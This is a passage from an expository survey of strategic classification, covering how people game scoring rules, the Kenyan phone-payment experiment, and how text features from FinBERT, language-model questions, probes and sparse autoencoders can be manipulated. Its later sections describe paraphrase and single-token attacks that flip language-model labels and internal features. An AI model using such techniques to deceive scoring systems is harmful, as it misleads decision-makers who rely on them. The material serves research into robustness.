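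But a rule can lead to improvement without using causal features. An exam score is an effect of knowledge, not a cause, yet an exam makes people study when studying is the easiest way to raise their score. Miller and colleagues give a numerical example in which a rule uses only an effect of the outcome. People improve the underlying cause if changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. If it is harder, they let the cause get worse, and the average outcome falls.

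### What causal features can guarantee

If a response improves the outcome, the decision-maker can be less strict. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that someone who changes her features becomes as likely to succeed as people who had those features all along. It proves that, with a single feature, the most accurate cutoff lies between the one that is best when nobody responds and the one that is best when every response is gaming. In the earlier lending example, those two cutoffs are 600 and 650. If the chance of repaying rises gradually with the score, applicants who improve just enough to pass a cutoff of 600 have only an even chance of repaying. At 650, the lender turns away people just below 600 who would have become good risks if the cutoff had been within their reach. The paper's assumption fails for a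 feature like books in the home.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal from non-causal features in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. Their model has the structure of the diagram above, with a hidden factor that affects both the outcome and the non-causal features. They first asked when a rule that uses only causal features makes no mistakes.

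Suppose that nobody who earns less than $20,000 repays, everybody who earns at least $30,000 does, and between those figures repayment depends on a background the lender can't observe. The lender approves anyone who earns at least $30,000. If everyone in the uncertain range is willing and able to earn up to $10,000 more, they all reach the cutoff and become good risks. Poorer applicants either fall short and are rightly rejected, or reach $30,000 and repay. The rule stays accurate even if some applicants would raise their income by more than $10,000, because the only way to pass is to earn more. If the rule also counted education, some could pass by getting a certificate instead.

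Góis and colleagues acknowledge that this result holds only if the range of uncertainty is limited and people can get out of it without too much difficulty. The perfect accuracy also burdens some people, since someone who earns $22,000 and would have repaid anyway must still find another $8,000.

When chance affects repayment at every income, no rule can be perfect. For this case Góis and colleagues measure error by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows without limit as a rule becomes more confident in a wrong prediction. They consider a rule fitted to old data, before anyone has responded to it, and split its later error into three parts:

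- the randomness of the outcome itself;
- incomplete information, the loss from not knowing the hidden factor;
- transfer error, the loss from relying on patterns that changed when people responded.

A rule that uses only causal features has no transfer error, because the relation between those features and the outcome stays the same. Its total error is at most H(U) + H(Y|X), where H is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), U is the hidden factor, Y is the outcome and X is the features. A rule that uses every feature loses less information, but its transfer error has no upper bound.

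The guarantee can be weak. If the hidden factor is as unpredictable as a coin toss, the limit is at least one bit, and a lender could match that by predicting a 50% chance of repayment for every applicant. The model also assumes that the hidden factor doesn't directly affect the causal features. Social background probably affects income, in which case part of the link between income and repayment in the old data would disappear when people raised their incomes.

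In simulations, the most accurate rule gave the non-causal feature less weight as subjects became willing to spend more, and eventually ignored it. When subjects spent more than the designer had planned for, a rule that used both features did badly, while one that used only the causal feature remained accurate.

### When subjects are better off

A decision-maker that starts to anticipate responses usually becomes stricter. In Góis and colleagues' model, this always hurts subjects who care only about being accepted. But acceptance can also do harm, as when a family loses its home after defaulting on a loan, or a student gets into a college and fails the courses. If δ is the value of acceptance and δ₂ the harm from an acceptance that ends in failure, subjects gain on average only if

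δ₂ > (average extra cost + δ × share who lose acceptance) / (share who no longer fail).

A stricter rule can prevent failures by leading people to improve instead of gaming, or by rejecting people who would have failed. Suppose that a loan is worth 5 to an applicant and that the stricter rule costs applicants an extra 0.6 each on average. Of every 100 applicants, 20 now improve instead of gaming, and 15 no longer get a loan, of whom 10 would have defaulted and 5 would have repaid. Applicants then gain on average if a default harms them by more than (0.6 + 5 × 0.15) / 0.30 = 4.5, which is somewhat less than the value of a loan. Even if they gain as a group, the 5 who would have repaid lose their loans.

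Milli and colleagues, by contrast, find that strategy-robust rules burden honest subjects. In their model, features do not affect outcomes, so a stricter rule cannot make anyone a better risk.

### Choosing again at every level

In the one-exam example, students crammed because it took less effort than learning the material. Careers and courses involve many tests, and skill carries over from one to the next. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a ladder of levels with rising standards and rewards. In each round, the subject takes a test and moves up, moves down or, if the result is unclear, stays where she is. Before the test she can improve, which raises both her skill and her score, or game, which raises only her score. Gaming takes less effort per point, and skill fades a little after every round.

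Suppose a level requires a score of 10 and people keep 90% of their skill between rounds. Someone who reached 10 honestly starts the next round at 9 and has to earn one point, which takes, say, 0.80 units of effort. Someone with no skill has to fake all 10 points every round, which takes 7.5 units at 0.75 per point.

Huang and colleagues compared a subject who never games with one who never improves. If the standards rise in small enough steps, the honest subject spends most of her time near the top level. The gaming subject's skill fades to nothing, and she stays around the highest level at which faking the whole score is worthwhile. With small steps, the honest subject can also end up better off overall, unless gaming takes far less effort than improving or the rewards are very large. Fading skill also limits how high a level the standards can motivate anyone to reach.

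In their simulations, which used the costs of 0.80 and 0.75, dividing the same climb into more levels increased the honest subject's advantage, as the theory predicts. But when subjects improved in fewer than about a tenth of the rounds and gamed in the rest, the decision-maker's accuracy fell sharply, because the occasional improvement took them to more levels where they could cheat. In another simulation, subjects could combine both actions and plan ahead. The best strategy could still involve more improving than gaming, even though improving cost more.

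The proofs cover only subjects who look one round ahead, and in the main simulations improving takes only 7% more effort than gaming. The model also assumes that people must repeat their gaming in every round. But a false degree stays on a résumé with no further effort, so a ladder of promotions would discourage it less than the model predicts.

### Should a rule use only causal features?

Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) is the largest test of whether models should drop every feature that isn't a cause. It covered 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only causal ones, both on the population they were trained on and on a new one.

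One reason is that the causal models left out so much information. Nastl and Hardt counted only 4 of 25 features as clear causes of diabetes, and 5 of 7,491 as clear causes of death in hospital. Effects of an outcome can also predict it well, as high blood pressure does for diabetes. Adding effects to the causal features improved accuracy on new populations.

But nobody in Nastl and Hardt's tests was trying to influence a decision. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks in which causal models had done worst. Many of the non-causal features had kept nearly the same relation to the outcome across populations, while supposedly causal ones, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had not. When Machlanski and colleagues reversed the effect of the non-causal features in artificial data,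 the model with only the causal feature predicted best. Gaming also weakens non-causal features, so Nastl and Hardt's results don't establish what happens when people respond to a rule. They do show that dropping such features makes predictions noticeably worse if little gaming occurs, and Nastl and Hardt's own simulations suggest that the change has to be large before causal features predict better.

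Decision-makers also rarely know the causes. Nastl and Hardt tried algorithms that infer them from data, but these either failed to run or chose features that predicted no better than the researchers' own selection. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies what to do with partial knowledge of the causes. For example, a lender could fit several models to its old loans, each with a different set of possibly stable features, and use a small number of recent loans to choose among them. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of recent cases needed is inversely proportional to the gap in error between the best model and its rivals. Large changes in the population tend to widen that gap, so heavy gaming would be easier to detect than light gaming. But the proof assumes the new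 population is fixed, and borrowers may respond again to whichever model the lender picks.

Even a lender that knows the causes may see only what applicants report about them. In the $30,000 example, an applicant who earns $22,000 can write down $30,000, so the rule is no longer guaranteed to be perfectly accurate, even though it uses only income. Huang and colleagues model this problem with a decision-maker who sees only a score that both honest work and gaming can raise. Kleinberg and Raghavan's test suggests a partial remedy: asking for several records that a real increase in income would change together, such as pay slips, bank statements and a tax return. An applicant who lies about income would have to forge all three.

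## Fitting a rule that expects manipulation: the Kenyan phone experiment

A lender planning for gaming needs to know how hard each feature is to change. Hardt and colleagues guessed this difficulty for their spam data, and much of the later theory relies on assumed values. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured it by paying people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones. They then fitted rules that took the difficulty into account and paid people according to those rules, sometimes showing them the rule and sometimes hiding it. They know of no earlier test of a strategy-robust rule on people who were responding to it. Their paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, is a later version of *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

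### How far a subject moves a feature

The rules in Kenya paid each subject α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and so on, where the x's are features, the β's are their weights and α is a flat amount. Each extra unit of a feature adds its weight to the payment, so everyone has some reason to game the rule, whereas an applicant who faces a cutoff gains nothing until she reaches it.

Under the model's assumptions, moving a feature by Δ units costs a subject ½cΔ², where c depends on the feature. The first small changes cost little, and each further unit costs more than the last. She continues until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when cΔ = β, so she moves the feature by β/c.

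The experiment's standard rule for guessing income lowered a person's payment by 0.395 US cents for each text she sent in a week. With the estimated cost c at 0.035, giving up the first text costs her about 0.02 cents, the eleventh costs 0.37, and the twelfth would cost 0.40, which is more than she would gain. The model therefore predicts that she will send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts. The strategy-robust rule lowered the payment by only 0.107 cents per text, so the predicted drop is about 3.

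With several features, the subject chooses x* to maximize β′x* − ½(x* − x)′C(x* − x), where x is her natural behavior and C is a matrix of costs. The entries off its diagonal allow for changes that make other changes easier. Setting the derivative to zero gives β = C(x* − x), so her best response is

x* = x + C⁻¹β.

The flat amount α drops out because it gives her no reason to change anything. People also differ in gaming ability, γ. Someone with a γ of 2 has half the usual costs, so they move every feature twice as far.

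### The strategy-robust estimator

Let y be the payment the decision-maker would choose if it knew everything about the subject. Ordinary regression picks the α and β that minimize the average of (y − α − β′x)², as if behavior would stay at x. The strategy-robust estimator puts the best response in its place and minimizes the average of

(y − α − β′(x + γC⁻¹β))².

The weights now appear twice, because they turn features into a payment and also give people a reason to change those features. The computer evaluates each candidate set of weights using the behavior those weights would produce. Frankel and Kartik's decision-maker made the same kind of advance commitment, which led to a lower weight than refitting would.

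If changing one feature doesn't affect the cost of changing another, gaming raises a subject's payment by γ(β₁²/c₁ + β₂²/c₂ + …). As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the increase harms accuracy only if γ varies from person to person.

The expression also gives each feature's contribution to gaming. Under the standard income rule, gaming adds about 5.4 cents to the payment of someone with average ability, and 4.5 cents of that comes from outgoing texts. The robust rule gives outgoing texts a smaller weight, and because the expression squares the weight, their contribution falls to 0.3 cents. The total falls to 1.2 cents. The robust rule also replaces incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

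LASSO, a standard way of simplifying a rule, can make this problem worse. It is a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the size of each weight, which shrinks all the weights and sets the smallest to zero. Suppose that two unrelated features have weights of 1.4 and 1 in data that nobody has gamed, and that the second is eight times harder to game. LASSO lowers both weights by the same amount, so a penalty just large enough to remove the second feature leaves the first with a weight of 0.4. The rule then depends entirely on the feature that is easier to game. In the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues remark that LASSO here "does exactly the wrong thing". As gaming gets easier, the strategy-robust estimator instead moves weight toward the feature that is harder to game.

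But the estimator doesn't always penalize gameable features. In the August 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate a case where the people the decision-maker is looking for are also the best at gaming. Gaming then lowers the squared error of ordinary regression from 24.6 to 20.5, and the strategy-robust rule, which uses the extra information gaming provides, lowers it to 10.4. When the same people are the worst at gaming, the error is 80.1 for ordinary regression and 29.5 for the strategy-robust rule.

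### Retraining in a simulation

Björkegren and colleagues ran a simulation to see how badly refitting can go. It used three features with true weights of 3, 0.1 and 0.1 and gaming difficulties of 1, 2 and 4. A random half of the subjects find gaming ten times as easy as the rest.

| Rule | Weights | Squared error on the data used to fit it | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
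| After one refit | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After two refits | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| After three refits | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The formula for the response explains the first row. Good gamers raise the first feature by about 30 units, which adds 90 to their score, while the others raise it by 3 units, which adds 9. Refitting on this distorted data moves the weight to the other two features. The rule then swings back and forth, like the single weight in the earlier example, and is still doing so after a thousand refits.

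Errors on the data used for fitting are small every time. A rule that ignored all three features and gave everyone the average would have an error of about 10, but the error of every refitted rule is far higher once people respond. The strategy-robust rule fits the original data worst, but it is the only rule in the table that beats the average then.

The simulation uses parameters that make manipulation very damaging. Refitting on all past data works much better than refitting on only the latest round. In the 2026 appendix, this reduces the error to 10.1 after two refits and eventually to 7.2, close to the strategy-robust rule's error, but the decision-maker first goes through two disastrous rounds. Björkegren and colleagues also simulated repeated refitting of LASSO using the costs measured in Kenya. Its performance came close to the strategy-robust rule's after about four rounds and then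 got worse, slightly for income and more seriously for intelligence, where it ended up less accurate than if it had never been refitted.

The strategy-robust rule depends on cost estimates that may be wrong. A similar simulation in the 2020 version doubled the estimated costs and ignored all interactions between features. The error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, compared with nearly 4,000 for ordinary regression. After two rounds of refitting on accumulated data, it fell to 2.5, so even a rough version of the rule may be a good starting point for a decision-maker that plans to retrain.

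### Paying people to game

The experiment took place in 2019 and early 2020 with the Busara Center, a behavioral research organization in Nairobi. Its staff helped 1,557 smartphone owners install an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as when they called or texted, which apps they opened and how full the battery was. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which people already try to game. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid people according to characteristics that phone use might reveal, such as income.

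Each Wednesday participants could accept a new "challenge". They had to opt in before they saw what it was, so that the particular challenge could not affect who took part. In some weeks they received a flat payment and had no reason to change anything, so the researchers could observe their natural behavior. In other weeks the app offered money for a single behavior, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few challenges deducted money instead. The researchers chose the behavior and the amount at random, so differences in behavior between people with different offers measure how easily people can change that behavior.

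Real borrowers would have months to discover tricks, but the study had only weeks. According to the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues therefore held focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behavior, and discussed such methods with every participant at the start. They compare this to hiring friendly hackers to find holes in a security system.

These offers produced the following estimates, where a higher cost means that the behavior is harder to change:

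| Behavior in a week | Cost c | Predicted change for 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received from 6 to 10 pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people outside the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texting was easier to change than calling. Behaviors that require someone else's cooperation can be harder to change, but incoming texts were almost as easy to change as outgoing ones, presumably because friends reply. Complicated features, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. Some predictive features were also open to manipulation. For example, average battery level was among the best predictors in the data, but people could raise it by keeping the phone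 plugged in.

People who rated their own technical skills as advanced found gaming only 9% easier than others did. Most of the variation came from differences the survey didn't capture. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The estimate in the 2020 version was 2.5 times.

The cost estimates for individual behaviors are uncertain. In a simpler analysis, paying one cent per text raised the number of texts by 24.5 a week, close to the prediction of 29, but with a standard error of 16.1. The high cost estimates are even less certain. For the average length of evening calls, the estimated cost was 19 during the experiment and 19,761 in the final analysis, so one can conclude little more than that people barely changed it. Payments for one behavior sometimes affected another. For example, people who earned money for missed incoming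 calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. But the researchers could not estimate most of these effects precisely and set them all to zero.

Participants also responded less to deductions than to rewards, but the model treats the two alike. The income rule deducts money for texts, so the predicted drop of 11 texts is probably too large.

### Hidden and disclosed rules

In the last eight weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app "guessed" that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each person a characteristic and a rule for guessing it, which was either standard (fitted with LASSO) or strategy-robust, and either hidden or disclosed. People with a hidden rule learned only the characteristic. People with a disclosed rule also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders. The robust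 rule for income, for example, paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. After people had seen the formula for a characteristic, the researchers never assigned them a hidden rule for it.

Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 39% when they had to guess. People who tried to look rich without knowing the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, although the rule rewarded the opposite. Those who knew the rule made more calls and sent fewer texts. However, none of these average responses to the income rules was statistically significant, and across all the rules only 17% of the changes made when people saw the formula were both significant and in the rewarded direction.

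The researchers measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical gap between what a person received and what she should have received given her actual characteristic. The figures below are in dollars and come from the 2026 appendix.

| | All characteristics: standard | All characteristics: robust | Income: standard | Income: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody games | 3.66 | 3.73 | 3.57 | 3.58 |
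| Predicted by the model when disclosed | 7.81 | 4.03 | 3.70 | 3.59 |
| Observed when hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Observed when disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 | 3.68 | 3.48 |

Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. A decision-maker that switched to robust rules when disclosing them would have had an error of $4.13, or 9.3% more than with the hidden standard rules, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Switching therefore removed 59% of the increase in error from disclosure. The 9.3% combines the effects of disclosure and of changing rules. The robust rules had an error about 11% higher when disclosed than when hidden.

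When both kinds of rule were disclosed, the robust ones were 11% more accurate than the standard ones, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the robust rule was 5% more accurate, but only 90 people saw the standard rule and 74 the robust one, so chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.495).

The model predicted the robust rules' error well, at $4.03 against an observed $4.13, so a decision-maker could estimate how much accuracy would be lost by disclosing such a rule before doing so. But the model greatly overestimated the damage to the standard rules. The 2026 appendix suggests that the method works less by predicting gaming exactly than by avoiding rules that are easy to game. The model had to allow for differences in people's ability to game the rules. Without those differences, it ranked the disclosed rules by accuracy no better than a model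 that assumed nobody would respond.

### How firm the 23% is

The size of the transparency cost depends on which characteristics Björkegren and colleagues chose. They looked for ones that phone use predicted relatively well and for which the standard and robust rules differed noticeably, and they acknowledge that this tends to favor rules that are sensitive to gaming. Some of the characteristics were themselves measures of phone use, such as the number of texts a participant had sent in her first week.

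Income was closer to what a lender or an aid program would want to know, but the phone data predicted it poorly. A regression with ten features explained under 3% of the variation in income, which lowers the typical error by only about 1% compared with paying everyone the same. Weak predictors get small weights, which give people little reason to game them. For someone of average ability, sending 11 fewer texts was worth about 4 cents, and the effort offset half of that gain. Disclosure raised the standard income rule's error by under 4%. The effect may be larger for a lender with better data, which would give its features larger weights and whose applicants would have a whole loan to gain.

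A robustness check in the appendix gives a further reason for doubt. Some participants had already practiced changing the behaviors that a later rule rewarded, because an earlier rule had paid them to do so. When these participants are excluded, the disclosed robust rules still do better than the disclosed standard ones, with errors of $4.11 and $4.68. But the hidden rules do worse than the disclosed ones, with errors of $4.41 and $5.12, so disclosure did not measurably increase error in this group. The estimates for hidden rules are noisy, with standard errors of $0.27 and $0.45. The advantage of robust rules under disclosure therefore looks more secure than any particular estimate of how much disclosure increases error.

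Björkegren and colleagues registered their plan in August 2019, before the final stage began, and one of its questions was whether transparent rules are easier to game. The appendix describes several later departures from the plan. A coding error slightly distorted the assumed spread of gaming ability in all but the last week, and the team lost a week of data to a server failure. These problems seem minor, since the median robust rule in the field achieved 90% of the improvement predicted for the final version.

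Other limits come from the design. Every rule was linear and used at most three features, partly so that people could read it on a small screen. A lender's model may use hundreds, and applicants might find it harder to work out what to change even if they could see the whole model. The experiment also treated each characteristic as fixed, so it counted every response as gaming rather than improvement.

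### Cheaper ways to estimate costs

Few decision-makers will pay over a thousand people to game their rules. The obvious shortcut is to leave out the features that look easiest to change. The 2026 appendix tests a version of this by restricting LASSO to the half of the behaviors that were harder to change and using the measured costs to predict its error under disclosure. For income, the predicted error was $3.60, compared with $3.88 for unrestricted LASSO and $3.59 for the strategy-robust rule, so the shortcut achieved nearly all of the gain. Because the shortcut also discarded useful information, its predicted error for intelligence was very slightly higher than that of unrestricted LASSO, though both round to $4.99.

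This shortcut still requires someone to know which features are hard to change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviors. Their predictions correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. Some respondents thought of tricks that a designer might miss. One said he would phone a friend and leave the line open all day if talking paid more than the call cost.

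Even these rough guesses improved the income rule in simulation. A robust rule fitted with the survey's costs had a predicted error of $3.64, achieving about four fifths of the improvement possible with the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference.

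## How written text triggers a feature: from word counts to concepts inside a model

A phone log already consists of numbers, such as texts sent in a week. An annual report or a cover letter does not, so anyone who wants to score it first needs a way to turn the writing into a feature. There are four common ways:

| Method | What goes in | What number comes out | What a writer could change |
|---|---|---|---|
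| Word list | The words of the document | Share of words that are on the list | Choice of words |
| Trained classifier | A sentence or passage | Probability of each label, such as "positive" | Wording and sentence pattern |
| Language model with a fixed question | The text and the question | A score, or 1 for yes and 0 for no | Content, phrasing, placement and surrounding text |
| Concept inside a network | The network's internal numbers as it processes the text | Strength of the concept | Any wording that shifts those numbers |

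Suppose an investor predicts earnings with a feature called "confidence in outlook". The name describes what the feature is supposed to measure, but its value depends only on its triggers, the inputs that raise or lower it. If most confident managers in the training data wrote "we are well positioned", the feature may respond to that phrase alone. A worried manager could then score high by copying the phrase, while a confident manager who writes more drily and leaves it out would score low.

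Even an accurately measured quality may not predict the outcome. A perfect detector of confidence, for example, might predict earnings poorly, since managers can be confident and wrong. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) includes such a quality in an artificial hiring test. The test's invented cover letters vary in 18 features, one of which, prose fluency, has no bearing on the job, so even an accurate measure of it would tell an employer nothing useful.

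The two gaps need different checks. An analyst can test whether a feature's name is accurate by changing the wording of a text while keeping its meaning, or by changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording. Testing whether the named quality matters requires data on what happened afterwards.

### Word lists and trained classifiers

Anyone can read a word list and see which words trigger the feature. If a list of negative words includes "losses" and "default", the sentence "Losses fell sharply and we avoided default" scores 29% negative because two of its seven words are on the list, even though the news is good. Anyone with the list can easily see and explain this error. The best-known list in finance is Loughran and McDonald's, and a later section describes how companies reacted to it.

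A trained classifier learns its triggers from labelled examples and stores them in millions of numerical weights, so people have to test it to find them. FinBERT, a widely used classifier for financial text, labels sentences positive, negative or neutral. In *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, Cioboata and Bildea (2026) tested whether its labels follow the meaning of a sentence. They started with 657 sentences of financial news and had a language model pick out the 317 that tied a named company to a figure. It then replaced the key financial term in each with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss", and left names and numbers unchanged.

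FinBERT gave the altered sentence the same label as the original in 288 of the 317 cases, or 90.85%. It called the news positive when Neste Oil's operating profit rose to €145 million, and also when operating cost rose to that amount in the altered sentence. But it caught some reversals, such as when Marimekko's growing profit became a growing loss. The label stayed the same for 94 of the 100 sentences FinBERT had first called negative and 191 of the 213 it had called positive.

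The exact rate is uncertain because Cioboata and Bildea counted every unchanged label as a failure and report no human check that each swap reversed the tone, so some of the 288 may not be errors. They also tested only one classifier. They suggest that FinBERT relies on verbs such as "rose" and on nearby figures. This fits their examples, but they did not measure how much weight FinBERT gave to the swapped words.

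To get a better score, a company needs wording that changes the model's label without changing the meaning. Cioboata and Bildea describe earlier work in which Turetken and Leippold (2024) used a general-purpose language model to paraphrase financial sentences. The paraphrases misled both FinBERT and a larger financial model, FinGPT, though human readers would not have noticed anything wrong.

### Asking a language model a fixed question

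A large language model can answer plain-language questions about a text, and a decision-maker can use the answers as features. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) builds each decision rule from ten yes-or-no features of this kind, each with a published weight. One task was to identify risky borrowers in home-equity credit data. When a language model judged the applicants directly, it labeled 81% of them risky, although only half were. The ten-feature rule had no such bias, and a credit officer could check each feature against the applicant's credit report.

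Even when a question is readable, someone must still decide what counts as a yes. In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) had four language models search 15,600 annual reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for economic shocks. The prompt defined a shock as an event that affected the whole economy or a sector and that, according to the filing, had affected or was affecting the company. The models could choose from 42 named events, such as Brexit, or use a residual label for anything else. Gun then changed only the rules for turning the models' stored answers into a yes or no.

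The table below shows one model's results on 8,987 filings. The last column compares how often flagged and unflagged filings showed signs of debt trouble, after adjusting for year, industry and the length of the Risk Factors section.

| Sections read | Labels counted | Filings flagged | Difference in debt trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Factors | Named events | 33.7% | −3.0 points |
| Risk Factors, Business, and management's discussion | Named events | 45.6% | −2.1 points |
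| Risk Factors | Named events and residual label | 69.0% | 0.0 points |
| All three | Named events and residual label | 89.4% | +5.3 points |

Companies "exposed to a shock" look financially healthier than others under the narrowest rules and less healthy under the broadest. This reversal occurred with all four models, though for two of them the change was small enough that it could be due to chance.

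Part of the reason is that text that didn't fit the residual label's name could still trigger it. Gun had two other language models audit a sample of the answers. Each rejected 17 of this model's 68 residual-label records because the event was not economy-wide or sector-wide, compared with at most 2 of 54 records with named events. Some of the rejected records described the company's own losses or bankruptcy, which naturally accompany debt trouble. When Gun dropped residual records that mentioned such terms, the figure fell from +5.3 points to +2.1.

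Supporting quotations did not prevent this. In the audited records from the Risk Factors sections, the first auditor found that at least 96% of the quotations supported the event, but only about 53% of the records described an effect the company had actually experienced. No human coders checked the auditors, so these percentages are provisional.

Where a company puts information can also affect whether a model records it. Unified Western Grocers discussed compliance with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an American corporate accounting law, in its Risk Factors but reported a related $1.3 million expense in management's discussion. One model recorded the named event only when the rule included that second section. Long documents can drop out altogether. Gun's original procedure discarded a model's whole response if any quotation failed an automatic check, which happened more often with longer sections.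 Only 77.6% of the Risk Factors sections passed for all four models. When Gun checked each type of answer separately, 98.6% passed for the shock question. An investor who recorded the missing answers as "no shock" would have made companies with long filings look safer than they were.

When a question asks for an overall judgment, a long document can also weaken the effect of a fact that the model is still able to report. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, inserted a specific risk, such as a settlement payment, into filings by 12 American companies and asked language models whether to sell the stock. In a filing of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the risk raised their main model's probability of "sell" by 3.2 percentage points. As they added unrelated text, the effect became indistinguishable from that of a neutral paragraph somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Yet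 at 128,000 tokens, the model could still report the risk correctly for all 12 companies when asked directly.

The same thing happened with 20 real disclosures in complete filings. The effect lasted longer in more capable models, and in the largest open model it was still 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens. Liu and Liu were not studying gaming, but their results imply that the length of a filing can change a model's judgment even when the facts about the company stay the same. Restating the relevant facts in a structured form just before the final question restored the effect, raising it to 8.5 points at full length. A decision-maker is therefore safer asking for specific facts first and basing the judgment on the answers.

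### Concepts inside a model

A neural network processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the network spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers have three main ways to extract readable features from these activations.

A concept bottleneck model scores its input on a set of named concepts, then makes its prediction from those scores. For text, language models often propose the concepts, as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses adjectives as concepts to recognize both hate speech and replies that counter it.

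A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on the activations of an existing network. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records the activations h₁, h₂ and so on for each text, and fits weights to separate the two groups:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

A probe uses the same arithmetic as a credit scorecard, except that its inputs are unreadable and only the total has a name. *Activations as Features* (2025) applies probes to essay scoring. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) discusses a common criticism that a probe may learn the concept from its training examples instead of detecting something the network already represents. Researchers can check for this by retraining the probe with shuffled labels. If it still does well, it can probably learn almost anything.

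Even a valid probe shows only that information is present at one point in the network. Liu and Liu found the content of the risk disclosure at the point where a model had read it, however long the document was, but standard probes could not find it at the point where the model made its investment judgment.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. Each feature is again a weighted sum of activations, but with low values set to zero. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the original activations from as few active features as possible, which tends to produce features that each respond to one recognizable theme.

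A language model then usually names each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a version in which the language model also reads texts that don't activate the feature at all. The name is a guess from examples. If every top passage is a confident forecast containing the same phrase, the feature might respond to "confidence in outlook" or to the phrase itself.

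Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, reversed this procedure. They chose 46 economic topics, had a language model write texts about each, and kept the 7,278 of 131,072 features that responded most strongly and selectively to one topic. To check the features' names, they artificially raised the features for a topic and asked the model for three financial concepts. When they raised the features for derivatives, the model produced words such as "option" and "call". This test shows that the features affect the model's output as expected, but not which inputs activate them, and a writer can change only the inputs.

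*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests more directly whether a feature's name is accurate. It takes the words that most strongly activate a supposed "reasoning" feature and inserts a few of them into text that contains no reasoning. A feature that really detected reasoning should barely respond. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool, developed partly at the American bank Capital One, that lets users type their own text and see whether it activates a given feature.

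### How easily internal concepts change

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much a text's active features change when one token changes. In the milder test, a language model replaced one word with a synonym. This hardly affected the meaning, but only about 66% to 73% of the most active features remained, depending on the model. No synonym switched on or off any of the individual features that Li and colleagues tracked, but they had chosen the features with the highest or lowest activation, which are probably the hardest to flip by accident.

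In the harsher test, a computer searched for the most damaging token. That token left only 20% to 30% of the original top features in place. The search could also switch off about 90% of the individual features it targeted. Results were similar across several models and sets of texts, including news headlines. The texts had at most about 30 tokens, so one token was a large part of each, and the same change in a long report would probably matter less.

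The altered texts had little effect on simple probes on the same networks. These probes detected broad properties, such as whether a headline was about business, and their rate of missed cases rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This suggests that the network still represented the overall meaning and that the instability arose mainly in the autoencoder. But the search had targeted the autoencoder's features, so the result doesn't show how well a probe would work on texts altered to target the probe itself.

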